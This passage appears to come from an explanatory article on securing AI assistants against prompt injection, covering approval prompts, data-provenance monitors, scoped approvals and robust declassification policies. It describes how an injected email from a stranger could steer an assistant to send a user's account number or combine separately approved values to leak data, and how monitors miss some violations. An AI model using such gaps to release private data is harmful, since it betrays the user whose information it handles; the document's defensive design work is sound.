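She may also be unable to foresee how the assistant will use what she approves. A PerMIT confirmation covers an exact value and a tool, but not the task, the date or the other arguments of the call. Suppose Alice confirms a stranger's address so the assistant can send a conference form there. A month later, she confirms a document reference for an email to her accountant. PerMIT would then let the assistant email that reference to the stranger without asking, because she has confirmed both values for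 the email tool. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can combine separately approved values without the user reviewing the combination.

### Showing the origin and limiting the approval

A better approval prompt would show Alice where the data came from. Microsoft recommends that dialogs highlight the origin of untrusted data and name anyone who would gain access to it. The software should take this information from its labels, which the attacker can't change, and not from the model's description. For the stranger's arrangement, the prompt would show that the text came from an unknown sender's email and that the message would disclose Alice's account number to that sender for the first time.

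This only works if the software has kept the data's history. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that gives every new file the ancestry of all the data that went into it, much as a join combines labels. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would have received no warning about the rest. When the monitor blocked calls itself, the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the user's restriction is clear enough for software to check, blocking the call is safer than asking a tired person to approve it.

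Limiting the scope and duration of an approval reduces the harm from a mistake. Louck's monitor accepts an approval only once and for one exact action, which would prevent the combination with the accountant's reference. PerMIT has no general expiry for personal confirmations. Jiang and colleagues mention time limits as a possible extension, but their proofs don't cover them.

Narrow approvals mean more prompts, which brings back the fatigue. A reasonable compromise is to let one approval cover a specific set of calls. For the ten-item to-do list, the software could show all ten planned calls, with their recipients and contents, and ask for a single approval that covers only those calls. This wouldn't work if later calls depended on the results of earlier ones.

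### Robust declassification

Some releases of private data shouldn't depend on an approval prompt. In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed a rule called robust declassification, under which an attacker must not be able to influence what a program releases. For an agent, this means private data may reach new people only if the agent's context was trusted when it decided to send the data.

Microsoft has written this rule as a working policy for messages to a Teams channel. The policy applies the two FIDES conditions, treating the channel's current members as the recipients. If neither condition holds, the software prompts the user with a list of the people who would gain access.

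An injection therefore can't release data to new readers by itself, but it can still trigger an approval prompt, and a careless approval would release the data. The policy refuses only if it can't complete its checks, such as when the membership lookup fails. For data as sensitive as an account number, a designer could replace the prompt with a refusal.

The rule also prevents some useful work. Dongol notes that it rejects an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, because the stranger's email determines whether the calendar is sent. To allow this, the user would have to endorse the check that recognises a meeting request. The policy allows any message from a trusted context, so Alice would defeat the rule by endorsing the stranger's note.

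Alice can often avoid both the endorsement and the prompt by changing the order of the work. If she tells the assistant which invoice has been paid before it opens any notes, it can write and send the message to the supplier from a trusted context. Notes it reads afterwards can't affect that message.
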